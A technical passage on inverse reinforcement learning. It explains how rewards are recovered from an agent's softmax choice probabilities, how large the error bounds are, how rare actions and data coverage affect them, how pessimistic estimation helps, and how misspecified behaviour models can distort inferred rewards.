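One way is to find an action whose reward the observer already knows in every state. Economists often use an action such as doing nothing and set its reward to zero. Call this the reference action $a_0$ and its known reward $g(s)$. Putting $a_0$ into the identity and rearranging gives

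$$f(s)=g(s)-\tau\log\pi(a_0|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)\,f(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes $a_0$ and receives $g(s)-\tau\log\pi(a_0|s)$ at each step. It is linear in $f$ and has exactly one bounded solution when $\gamma<1$.

In the two-state example from earlier, top leads from the first state to the second, middle and bottom keep the agent in the first state, and every action in the second state leads back to the first. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=1$. Suppose the agent has its usual choice probabilities in the first state and chooses evenly in the second, and middle has a known reward of 0 in both. Then $f$ is 14.08 in the first state and 13.77 in the second. In the first state, the rewards for top, middle and bottom are 1.278, 0 and -1. In the second, they are all 0. In the first state, top's reward is 1.278 higher than middle's, although its choice value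 is only 1 higher, because top leads to a state where $f$ is 0.309 lower.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this to cases where no single action has a known reward. The observer only needs to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy $\mu$. Averaging the identity over $\mu$ gives the same kind of equation for $f$. For example, a hospital may have separate records of how patients in each condition fared on average that don't show which treatment each one received. If the doctors being observed treated those patients, the records give the average reward under the doctors' own policy.

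Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use no outside information about rewards. They choose the $f$ that minimises a weighted average of the squared reward, and call the result the least-squares reward. It is unique under a mild condition on the transitions, but it need not be the agent's actual reward. With equal weights on all six state-action pairs, the least-squares rewards in the two-state example are 0.725, -0.188 and -1.188 in the first state and 0.217 for every action in the second. These rewards produce exactly the same choices as before, but the gap between the top and middle rewards in the first state is 0.913 instead of 1.278. More data brings the estimate closer to the least-squares reward but does not reduce this difference.

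### The error factor

Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities and uses a reference action, and the estimate of $\log\pi(a|s)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every state and action. In the equation for $f$, each step's payoff is then wrong by at most $\tau\varepsilon$. The errors add up along the path with weights 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, so $f$ is wrong by at most $\tau\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The reward contains the log-probability once, $f$ at the current state, and $\gamma$ times the expected $f$ at the next one. Adding the three errors gives

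$$|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|\;\le\;\tau\varepsilon+\frac{\tau\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\tau\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2\tau\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\tau=1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the three terms are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, which add up to 1.0. An error of about 5 percent in the choice probabilities could therefore produce a reward error as large as the difference in value between top and middle.

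The limit can't be lower without further assumptions. Suppose there are two states, each with the actions "stay" and "move", and "stay" is the reference action. Suppose also that the estimated log-probability of staying is 0.05 too low in the first state and 0.05 too high in the second. Then $f$ is 0.5 too high in the first state and 0.5 too low in the second. If the estimated log-probability of moving from the first state is also 0.05 too high, the estimated reward for that move is too high by exactly 1.0.

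Errors this large require $f$ to be wrong by different amounts in different places. Subtracting the identity for $a_0$ from the one for $a$ shows why:

$$r(s,a)-g(s)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)}-\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a_0)\big)f(s')$$

The first term is the difference in choice value, and a constant added to $f$ drops out of the second. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between where an action leads and where the reference action leads from the same state. It is 0 if both actions always lead to the same distribution of next states, and 1 if for some action the two sets of next states don't overlap. The reward error is then at most

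$$2\tau\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{\gamma D}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

With the same numbers as above, this is 0.1 for $D=0$, 0.19 for $D=0.1$ and 1.0 for $D=1$.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same effect in the ordinary problem of computing a value function. Adding a constant $C$ to the correct values changes the error in the Bellman equation by only $(1-\gamma)C$. The general level of the values is therefore hard to determine when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but an agent's best action does not depend on that level.

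Much of the error usually cancels, as it does in the sample with counts of 650, 255 and 95. If those are the counts in the first state and the observer knows the probabilities in the second, the estimate of $f$ is 0.41 too low in the first state and 0.37 too low in the second. The estimated reward for top is 1.177, 0.10 below the true 1.278. The largest error in a log-probability is 0.054, which gives a bound of 1.07 on the reward error.

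The earlier bounds on $\theta$ can supply $\varepsilon$, because the error in any log-probability is at most the largest error in a value difference in the same state. In the one-state example with 1,000 choices, the bound in the norm of the Fisher information limits that largest error to $3.90\times0.21=0.82$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this limits the error in rewards to about 16, if the agent's other states are no harder to estimate. This argument has a gap, because the bounds on $\theta$ cover errors only in the observed states, while $f$ adds up errors in every state that the reference action can reach.

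The results above assume soft $Q$, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the optimal $Q$. For an agent with optimal $Q$, the identity contains $\log(\pi(a|s)/\max_b\pi(b|s))$ in place of $\log\pi(a|s)$, and $f$ is the optimal value. The error bound has the same form if every value difference is off by at most $\tau\varepsilon$, but the reward changes. In the two-state example, the reward for top is 1.9 instead of 1.278, with the same choice probabilities and reference rewards.

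### Rare actions and the choice of reference

The bound uses the largest error in any log-probability, which usually comes from a rare action. If an action has probability $\pi$, the log of its observed frequency after $n$ choices in a state has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-\pi)/(n\pi)}$. The table gives this standard error for 1,000 choices, and the last column multiplies it by $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 for $\gamma=0.9$.

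| Action | Probability | Standard error of its log-probability | Multiplied by 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.665 | 0.022 | 0.43 |
| Middle | 0.245 | 0.056 | 1.06 |
| Bottom | 0.090 | 0.101 | 1.91 |
| One chosen once in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 19 |

The multiplied column matters only for the reference action. An error in the reference action's log-probability enters $f$ and can count up to 19 times in another action's reward, while an error in any other action's log-probability affects only that action's reward and counts once. An observer who knows the rewards of several actions should therefore choose one that the agent takes often as the reference. If bottom is the reference action, its rarity makes every other reward less accurate.

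Even for the reference action, a factor of 19 requires the errors to have the same sign at every step along a path. If each state has its own data, the errors are independent and partly cancel. Suppose the reference action leads to a new state at every step, and the log-probability in each state has standard error $\sigma$. Then the standard error of $f$ is $\tau\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or $2.3\,\tau\sigma$ when $\gamma=0.9$, instead of $10\,\tau\sigma$.

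### When the transitions are estimates too

Unlike fitting the linear-Q model, the conversion to rewards requires the transition probabilities. Suppose that for every state and action, the estimated distribution of the next state is within $\eta$ of the true one in total variation, and let $R_f$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $f$. Repeating the derivation gives

$$|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|\;\le\;\frac{2(\tau\varepsilon+\gamma\eta R_f)}{1-\gamma}$$

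For $\gamma=0.9$, $\eta=0.02$ and $R_f=5$, the transitions alone contribute up to 1.8. The range $R_f$ can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this part of the bound then grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Transition probabilities are also harder to estimate for rare actions. If an observer has seen bottom 90 times and it leads to two states with equal probability, the estimated probability of either state has a standard error of 0.053. If transitions are deterministic, one observation of each action in each state is enough to learn them.

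### The two-step method in econometrics

Estimating choice probabilities first and rewards second is an old idea in economics. As van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus describe in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that the choice probabilities determine the differences in choice value. This let them estimate the parameters of a reward model without solving the agent's planning problem again for every candidate parameter, which Rust's method required.

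However, errors in the first step carry over into the second. Zeng and colleagues warn that two-step estimates can have substantial bias in small samples if the first-step probabilities are poor, which is likely when there are many states and the observer uses raw frequencies. Part of the bias arises because the logarithm of an observed frequency is too low on average, even though the frequency itself is right on average. For bottom, this bias is about 0.05 after 100 choices. Such biases all have the same sign, so unlike independent random errors, they do not average out over many states. Later methods reduce the bias by alternating between the two steps, but they require considerably more computation.

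Hotz and Miller's method still assumes a reward model with a limited number of parameters. Some newer methods keep the two steps but drop this assumption, estimating rewards using only the classifier and the Bellman equation.

### A finite-sample bound for two-step estimates

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives one such method, GenPQR, with an error bound. The observer first fits $\log\pi$ with any method for predicting the agent's actions, then solves the Bellman equation by repeated regression. In each round, the regression target is $\log\hat\pi(a|s)-g(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the current estimate of the reference policy's value at the next observed state. Because the regressions use the observed next states directly, they need no separate model of the transitions.

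The bound measures errors as a root-mean-square over the states and actions in the data, written $\|\cdot\|$, instead of taking the largest one. With $\tau=1$, it is

$$\|\hat r-r\|\;\le\;\sqrt{C_0}\left(e_Q+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_1}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\|\log\hat\pi-\log\pi\|\right)$$

where $e_Q$ is the error left by the regressions. $C_0$ is the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability for an action to the agent's. For a single reference action, this is 1 divided by the lowest probability with which the agent takes it. $C_1$ is $C_0$ times two factors that compare the states in the data with the states that the reference policy visits in the long run.

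Changing the norm therefore does not remove the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it makes explicit how much a rare reference action increases the bound. In the one-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, where the two state factors equal 1, the bound multiplies the policy error by 15 if the reference action is top and by 103 if it is bottom.

With $n$ observed transitions, the resulting error in the reward is, up to logarithms, at most of order

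$$\frac{\sqrt{C_0C_1}}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_Q}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{p_{\min}\,n}}\right)$$

plus an error for anything the regression functions can't represent. Here $d_\pi$ and $d_Q$ measure the complexity of the models for the policy and for $Q$, and $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on both the true and the estimated choice probabilities. The rate is the familiar $1/\sqrt n$.

The number of actions does not appear explicitly, but it affects several of these quantities. If all actions are equally likely and one of them is the reference, $C_0=|A|$ and $p_{\min}=1/|A|$, so the policy term grows as $|A|^{3/2}$ even when $d_\pi$ stays fixed. If the observer instead knows the average reward under the agent's own policy, $C_0=1$ and the term grows only as $\sqrt{|A|}$.

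Most of this last factor is avoidable. It comes from bounding the error in $\log\pi$ using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which introduces a factor of $\sqrt{2/p_{\min}}$. Belomestny and colleagues prove an inequality for the same two quantities with a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/p_{\min})+2}$. For $p_{\min}=0.01$, this lowers the factor from 14.1 to 2.6. The improvement is possible because this norm, like the Fisher norm, weights each action by its probability.

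The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that solves for $f$ using only the transitions that follow the reference action. GenPQR's regressions use the transitions that follow all actions. With 2,500 simulated trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the reference action's appearances from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's mean squared reward error was above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. When the reference action was common, the errors were 0.70 for DeepPQR and 0.60 for GenPQR. In a separate experiment with 20 actions, GenPQR's squared error fell from 0.44 to 0.21 after adding 5,000 trajectories that recorded outcomes but not actions, which gave the observer the average reward in each state.

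### One long record of behaviour

The method of Belomestny and colleagues also starts with a maximum-likelihood estimate of the policy, but their data are a single sequence of $N$ states and actions instead of independent observations. They assume that the influence of the starting point fades at a steady rate, described by a mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$. The observer knows the transition probabilities, and every policy in the model gives each action a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. The covering number of the policy class, which is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class, grows like that of a model with $k$ parameters.

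If the class contains the true policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate of the least-squares reward satisfies

$$\|\hat r-r_{\text{LS}}\|^2\;\le\;C\,\tau^2\,W\Big(\log\frac1{p_{\min}}+2\Big)^2\,\frac{t_{\text{mix}}\big(k\log N+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{N}$$

up to constants inside the logarithm of $N$. The squared error falls as $1/N$, so the error falls as $1/\sqrt N$, apart from logarithms. Dependence between observations in effect reduces the sample size from $N$ to $N/t_{\text{mix}}$.

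The bound has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For given transitions and weights, the least-squares reward is $\tau\log\pi$ minus its projection onto the set of possible shaping terms. Subtracting this projection cannot increase an error's weighted norm, so errors in $\log\pi$ do not build up over the horizon. A long horizon can still affect the bound through $p_{\min}$, because it allows larger differences in choice value and therefore rarer actions. The factor is absent because of the convention for choosing $f$, so its absence does not mean that the observer can estimate the agent's actual reward with an error bound that lacks the factor.

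The factor $W$ depends on the weights in the least-squares step. The theorem defines it as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, but the proof requires first dividing each weight by how often the agent visits that state and action. This division matters when some actions are rare. In a one-state problem with equal weights, the least-squares reward is $\tau\log\pi$ minus its unweighted average over the actions, so an error in the log-probability of one rare action shifts the rewards of all the others. In the running example, $W$ is 1 under the theorem's definition and 7.4 under the one the proof requires.

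They also treat policies too complicated for a fixed number of parameters. Suppose the state is a point in an $m$-dimensional cube and the choice values are smooth functions of it, with about $\beta$ derivatives. Using neural networks of a suitable size, the squared reward error falls as

$$|A|\left(\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{N}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+m)}$$

up to logarithms and other factors. With $m=4$ and $\beta=2$ the exponent is 1/2, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

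A lower bound in the same paper has the same exponent, which supports the claim that no estimator can converge faster. The lower bound applies to independent observations and to the error at a single state and action, whereas the upper bound applies to a dependent sequence and an average error. The factors $|A|$ and $t_{\text{mix}}$ do not appear in the lower bound, so it may be possible to remove them from the upper bound.

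### Intervals for rewards

For a small problem, an observer can get an approximate interval by writing the reward in terms of the log-probabilities and applying the large-sample formula. In the two-state example with middle as the reference action, the solution for $f$ simplifies the reward of top to

$$r(\text{top})=\log\pi_1(\text{top})-1.9\log\pi_1(\text{middle})+0.9\log\pi_2(\text{middle})$$

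where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the choice probabilities in the two states. After 1,000 choices in the first state and about 665 in the second, the standard error of the estimate is 0.134, compared with 0.075 for the gap in choice value between top and middle. For the sample above, with nearly even choices in the second state, the 95 percent interval for top's reward is 0.92 to 1.44, which contains the true 1.278.

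Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the standard error only to 0.140, while the worst-case factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ grows from 20 to 200. The standard error grows less because the agent keeps returning to the first state whatever it does, so most of the error in $f$ is common to both states and cancels.

This calculation relies on a simple model of the policy. With many states, the observer may want a flexible model such as a neural network, whose errors can bias the estimated reward by more than the standard error. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to the estimate that removes the first-order effect of errors in the fitted policy and transitions, and by fitting both on separate data. If the error in $\log\pi$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ independent trajectories, and the other fitted quantities are accurate enough, the corrected estimate is approximately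 normal with a standard error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Under their assumptions, no regular estimator has a smaller standard error in large samples.

The theorem requires every action to have a probability above some positive limit. The number of actions and the horizon affect the variance but do not appear as separate factors. The theorem covers only summaries that change smoothly with the policy and the transitions, such as an average reward or a coefficient in a reward formula. It gives no guarantee at a fixed sample size.

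The method was applied to 731 episodes of illness among employed people in a 1987 American survey. On each day of an episode, a person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Working without seeing a doctor is the reference action, with a reward of 0. The table gives the estimated rewards at the start of an illness, with 95 percent intervals, for three assumed discount factors.

| Choice | $\gamma=0.90$ | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
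|---|---|---|---|
| Work, see a doctor | -1.51 (-1.90 to -1.12) | -1.32 (-1.78 to -0.86) | -1.05 (-1.62 to -0.48) |
| Stay home, no doctor | 0.18 (-0.08 to 0.43) | 0.46 (0.15 to 0.77) | 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) |
| Stay home, see a doctor | -1.56 (-1.99 to -1.13) | -1.09 (-1.68 to -0.50) | -0.40 (-1.29 to 0.48) |

From the first column to the last, the intervals become 1.4 to 2 times as wide, although $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows tenfold. Episodes lasted about seven days on average, which probably left the errors little time to build up. The estimates also change a good deal with $\gamma$. For example, the reward for staying home without seeing a doctor may be zero if $\gamma=0.90$ but is clearly positive if $\gamma=0.95$. Each interval treats $\gamma$ as known, so none includes the uncertainty about $\gamma$.

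The observer does not need $f$ to compare two policies in the same environment with the same $\gamma$. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the observer can use $\log\pi$ itself as the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues did this with the illness data to estimate the effect of ruling out doctor's visits for the first three days. The estimated change in value was 0.38, 0.38 and 0.41 for the three discount factors, so it varied much less than the rewards did. The change is positive because it includes the low reward of a visit but not the unobserved reasons that made people go.

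Their simulations test intervals for the values of policies, not for individual rewards. In six settings with 300 repetitions each, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value between 90 and 97 percent of the time, and coverage was closest to 95 percent in the larger samples. An observer who wants to rely on an interval for a reward would need to run a similar test with known rewards and a reference action as rare as the one in the data.

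## What the bound does not cover

An observer can report a small error and still be badly wrong about the agent's rewards. This can happen when the data cover some states and features poorly, because the norm in the bound gives those little weight. It can also happen when the agent doesn't choose by softmax. The estimate then approaches the softmax model closest to the agent's behaviour, and the bound limits only the estimate's distance from that model.

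### A small error and a bad decision

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives an example of poor coverage. It has one state and four actions, the reward is linear with weights $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, and the limit $B$ is 2. In each comparison, a person makes a softmax choice between two actions. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and only one is between $a_2$ and $a_3$.

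| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | -0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | -1 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The best action is $a_4$. No comparison includes it, but its reward equals the second weight, which can be estimated well from the $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of $a_2$ and $a_3$. The person picks the worse action, $a_2$, with probability 0.269. If so, no other comparison offsets this choice, and maximum likelihood raises the first weight until it hits the limit $B$, at about 1.36. The estimated reward of $a_1$ is then about 1.46, so a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate, picks $a_1$ and gets 1 less reward than it would from $a_4$.

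More comparisons of $a_1$ and $a_2$ don't help. The theorem says that the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n$ above 1, and for large $n$ the average loss is in fact about 0.27. (The printed proof uses $n>500$ in one step, but the conclusion also holds for smaller samples.)

The reported error shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, even though the first weight remains wrong by 2.36. This error is measured in the norm of $\Sigma$, which for comparisons is the average outer product of the feature differences between the two actions compared. Here the entry of $\Sigma$ for the first weight is only $1/n$, so the mistake in that weight adds just 0.075 to the reported error after 1,000 comparisons and 0.0075 after 100,000.

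### Choosing by the lower limit

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise actions whose rewards are uncertain. Let $w$ be the high-probability limit on the error in the norm of $\Sigma$, and let $v$ be a fixed reference vector. Instead of the estimated reward, the policy maximises its lower limit,

$$(\phi(a)-v)^\top\hat\theta-w\,\|\phi(a)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

Pessimistic maximum likelihood rates each action by the lowest reward, relative to the reference, that any weights within distance $w$ of the estimate would give it. Its loss is at most of order $w$ times the length of $\phi(a^*)-v$ in the norm of $\Sigma^{-1}$, where $a^*$ is the best action. The data therefore need to cover only the best action well.

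With $v=0$ and $n=1{,}000$, the length is 31.6 for $a_1$ and $a_2$, 0 for $a_3$ and 1.0 for $a_4$. The penalty on $a_1$ and $a_2$ stays constant as $n$ grows, because the length grows as $\sqrt n$ while $w$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty on $a_4$ shrinks, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if this length is at most $\Lambda$ for the best action, no method can guarantee a loss below order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. The pessimistic policy therefore has the best possible rate.

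The simulation of the example used $n$ between 10 and 500, with 100 runs at each sample size. The error, measured in the norm induced by $\Sigma$, fell as $n$ grew, but the greedy policy still performed badly. The loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero.

The theoretical value of $w$ would not have produced that result at these sample sizes. With $C=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and this example's curvature constant of 0.105, $w=23.3/\sqrt n$. The lower limit for $a_4$ then becomes positive only after about 54,000 comparisons, and until then the policy picks $a_3$ and loses 0.1 every time. The simulation presumably used a much smaller $w$.

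The choice of $v$ matters even more. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is that of $a_2$ because it appears in every comparison. Relative to $a_2$, the lengths are 1.0 for $a_1$ and 31.6 for $a_3$ and $a_4$. With the theoretical $w$, the policy then picks $a_2$ or $a_1$ and loses at least 1 every time, which is worse than the greedy policy. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound no longer shrinks when the length for the best action grows as $\sqrt n$. Pessimism protects against doing much worse than the reference, so the reference should be an action that the observer already knows is acceptable.

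### Coverage when the agent chooses from all actions

A softmax choice from a full set of actions compares the chosen action with all the others at once. If the person in the example chose freely among the four actions, they would take $a_1$ to $a_4$ with probabilities 0.14, 0.13, 0.35 and 0.38, and the estimates of all the gaps would improve together. For choice data, poor coverage usually comes from states the agent rarely visits.

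Suppose the observer sees 999 choices in the state of the running example and one choice in a second state. The second state has the same three values but its own features. The action the agent takes there gets the highest estimate, so a greedy policy chooses that action and loses 0.42 on average in that state, however many choices the observer sees in the first. A root-mean-square error of 3 in the second state's value differences adds only 0.095 to the error measured in the norm of $\Sigma$, about as much as sampling noise from the first state.

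An observer can check coverage before relying on an estimate. Let $c$ be the feature vector of interest, such as the difference between two actions in some state. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|c^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)|\;\le\;\|c\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma$$

The reported error can grow by a factor equal to the length of $c$ in the norm of $\Sigma^{-1}$. For two actions in a state that accounts for $m$ of the $n$ choices, with separate features for each action, this factor is $\sqrt{|A|n/m}$.

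| Visits to the state, out of 1,000 | Length | Possible error in a gap if the reported error is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 54.8 | 2.74 |

In the sample with counts of 650, 255 and 95, multiplying the error of 0.048 by 1.73 gives a limit of 0.082. The largest actual error in a gap is 0.077.

A ridge term can hide directions that the data do not determine, because it limits the length to at most $\|c\|/\sqrt\lambda$. The observer should therefore check for such directions before adding the ridge.

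The length also doesn't account for rare actions, because $\Sigma$ counts all the actions in a state equally. If the values are 4, 0 and -4, the length for the top action against the bottom action is still 1.7, but it is 55 in the norm of $F^{-1}$, because the agent takes the bottom action only once in about 3,000 choices. Comparing the lengths in the two norms shows whether the problem is a rare state or a rare action.

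When the observer can choose the next comparison, Zhu and colleagues suggest the one whose feature difference is longest in the norm of $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$. In their four-action example, devoting 100 of the 1,000 comparisons to $a_2$ and $a_3$ would cut the length for $a_2$ from 31.6 to 3.2.

### Pessimism about later actions

A pessimistic policy is harder to construct when the weights describe $Q$ instead of the reward. Zhu and colleagues extend their method to whole trajectories, where the weights describe the reward and the expected total reward of any policy is linear in them. They leave open the case of softmax choices based on the optimal $Q$.

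The optimal $Q$ assumes the best possible later actions, which a cautious policy may avoid. Suppose going right leads to a state with two actions, one reliably worth 1 and the other with an estimated value of 5 based on a single observation. The estimated optimal $Q$ of going right is calculated from the 5, but a cautious policy would take the 1. To choose between left and right, the observer needs a lower bound on what the cautious policy will actually earn, which a bound on the error in the optimal $Q$ doesn't provide. If the data cover every direction well, this problem doesn't arise, because the greedy policy is then good enough.

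This problem may be avoidable if the agent uses soft $Q$, because $\log\pi$ can then serve as the reward when comparing policies in the same environment, as described earlier. An observer who knows the transitions could use error bounds on $\log\pi$ to derive a lower bound on the value of any policy. The calculation would be harder than the one above because $\log\pi$ is not linear in $\theta$, and the method would need its own proof of how fast the loss shrinks.

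### The closest softmax model

Now suppose that coverage is good but the agent is not a softmax chooser. Let $\pi$ be its actual choice probabilities. As data accumulate, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to

$$\theta_\star=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_s\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}$$

which is the softmax model with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent. The distance from the estimate to the true weights is at most the distance from the estimate to $\theta_\star$ plus the distance from $\theta_\star$ to the true weights. More data reduce only the first part.

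The theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explicitly allows for this case, since it bounds the estimate's distance to $\theta_\star$. Above the same threshold, the divergence between the agent's trajectories and the fitted model's is at most a constant times the smallest divergence that any allowed weights could achieve, plus a term of order $1/n$. Their argument also works with the constant equal to 1. So the fitted model predicts the agent nearly as well as any model of its kind could. The theorem does not limit how far $\theta_\star$ is from the agent's actual rewards.

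A reward that is not linear in its parameters causes a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound for comparisons to such rewards, including neural networks, but the extended bound has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward bends as the parameters change. This term does not shrink as $n$ grows, and they leave how to remove it as an open question.

### An option listed twice

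In Debreu's example, an agent likes a bicycle and a pony equally. Suppose the observer lists the bicycle twice, perhaps because the data record its colour, which the agent doesn't care about. The agent takes each bicycle with probability 1/4 and the pony with probability 1/2. The softmax fit then puts the pony above either bicycle by

$$\log\frac{1/2}{1/4}=\log2\approx0.693$$

With typical counts from 1,000 choices, the 95 percent interval for this gap is 0.54 to 0.85, and with 100,000 choices it is 0.68 to 0.71. The interval narrows around a number unrelated to the agent's preferences. Robust standard errors don't help, because they correct only the interval's width.

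The error can also reverse a preference. Suppose the bicycle is better by 0.3 and the agent makes a softmax choice between the two kinds of option. It takes a bicycle with probability 0.574 and the pony with probability 0.426. The two bicycles split their probability equally, at 0.287 each, so the fitted reward is 0.39 higher for the pony. The fit ranks the pony above the bicycle whenever the bicycle's true advantage is less than $\log2$.

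Merging the two bicycles fixes the estimate for this agent, but it would be a mistake for an agent like Rust's, which benefits from having a second bicycle to choose from. When options are similar but not identical, economists often use a nested logit, in which the agent first chooses a group and then an option within it.

An observer may also include options that the agent doesn't know about, and then infer that they are bad because the agent never chooses them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that assuming the wrong set of options can in some cases be catastrophic for reward inference.

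### Small departures from softmax

No model of human behaviour is exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore examines whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a positive result and a negative one. The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any data set and any assumed model, there is an agent that is arbitrarily close to the model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, in every state and for every reward, but using the model to infer the reward parameters from the agent's actions gives a large error. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameters. The construction changes the agent's behaviour only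 at the exact actions in the data. This keeps the divergence small because a probability density over continuous actions can change a lot at a few points without changing much overall. Hong and colleagues consider such an agent contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

The positive result assumes that the log-likelihood curves by at least some amount $c>0$ in every direction. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the divergence between the agent and the model at the true reward. The proof is short when data is unlimited. The fitted weights minimise the divergence from the agent, and moving a distance $r$ away from them raises it by at least $cr^2/2$. The divergence at the true weights is a known amount $D$, so if the true weights are a distance $r$ from the fitted ones, then $cr^2/2\le D$.

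Whether this is reassuring depends on $c$, which is small when the agent rarely takes some actions. Suppose an agent makes softmax choices 99 percent of the time and picks at random the other 1 percent. The table assumes unlimited data and compares the running example with a less noisy agent whose values are 4, 0 and -4.

| | Values 1, 0, -1 | Values 4, 0, -4 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from softmax | 0.00004 | 0.006 |
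| Estimated gap, top to middle | 0.99 | 3.83 |
| Estimated gap, middle to bottom | 0.98 | 1.75 |
| Length of the error in the weights | 0.023 | 1.9 |
| Limit from the positive result | 0.028 | 4.8 or more |

The slips hardly matter for the noisier agent, but they account for most of the less noisy agent's choices of the bottom action. As a result, its estimated reward gap between the middle and bottom actions falls from 4 to 1.75. A 1 percent departure from softmax can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how rarely the agent chooses the worst actions.

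Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander. When their curvature assumption was likely to hold, neither small departures from the assumed model nor a bias derived from real human demonstrations caused large reward errors. They conclude that better models of human behaviour will lead to better reward estimates.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm that various biases do to reward inference with the harm done by ignoring them. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming softmax choice did far more harm than biases the observer knew about. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

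### What a wrong model preserves

An observer may not need the exact reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when a wrong model still leads to a reward that has the same optimal policies as the true reward, or that ranks all policies in the same order. It assumes unlimited data.

| Model that the observer fits | Same optimal policies | Same order of all policies |
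|---|---|---|
| Softmax on optimal $Q$ | If the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only if the agent is such a softmax chooser, at any temperature |
| Softmax on soft $Q$ | No simple condition | Only if the agent is such a softmax chooser, at any temperature |
| Perfectly optimal agent | No wrong model is safe | Never, even if the model is right |

The agent that slips 1 percent of the time meets the condition in the first row, so the observer still learns what the agent should do. The agent with two bicycles doesn't meet it, because it chooses the pony most often even when the bicycles are better.

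For every model in the table, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change even the optimal policies. For example, suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.5$ chooses equally often between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later. An observer who knows the first reward but assumes $\gamma=0.9$ infers that the second is only about 1.11. Under the 2022 result, even a slight change in the optimal policies counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct $\gamma$ would usually give similar policies.

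Their 2024 paper measures the size of the error instead. To calculate the STARC distance between two rewards, they remove whatever potential shaping could change, scale each reward to length one, and take half the distance between the results. The STARC distance ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

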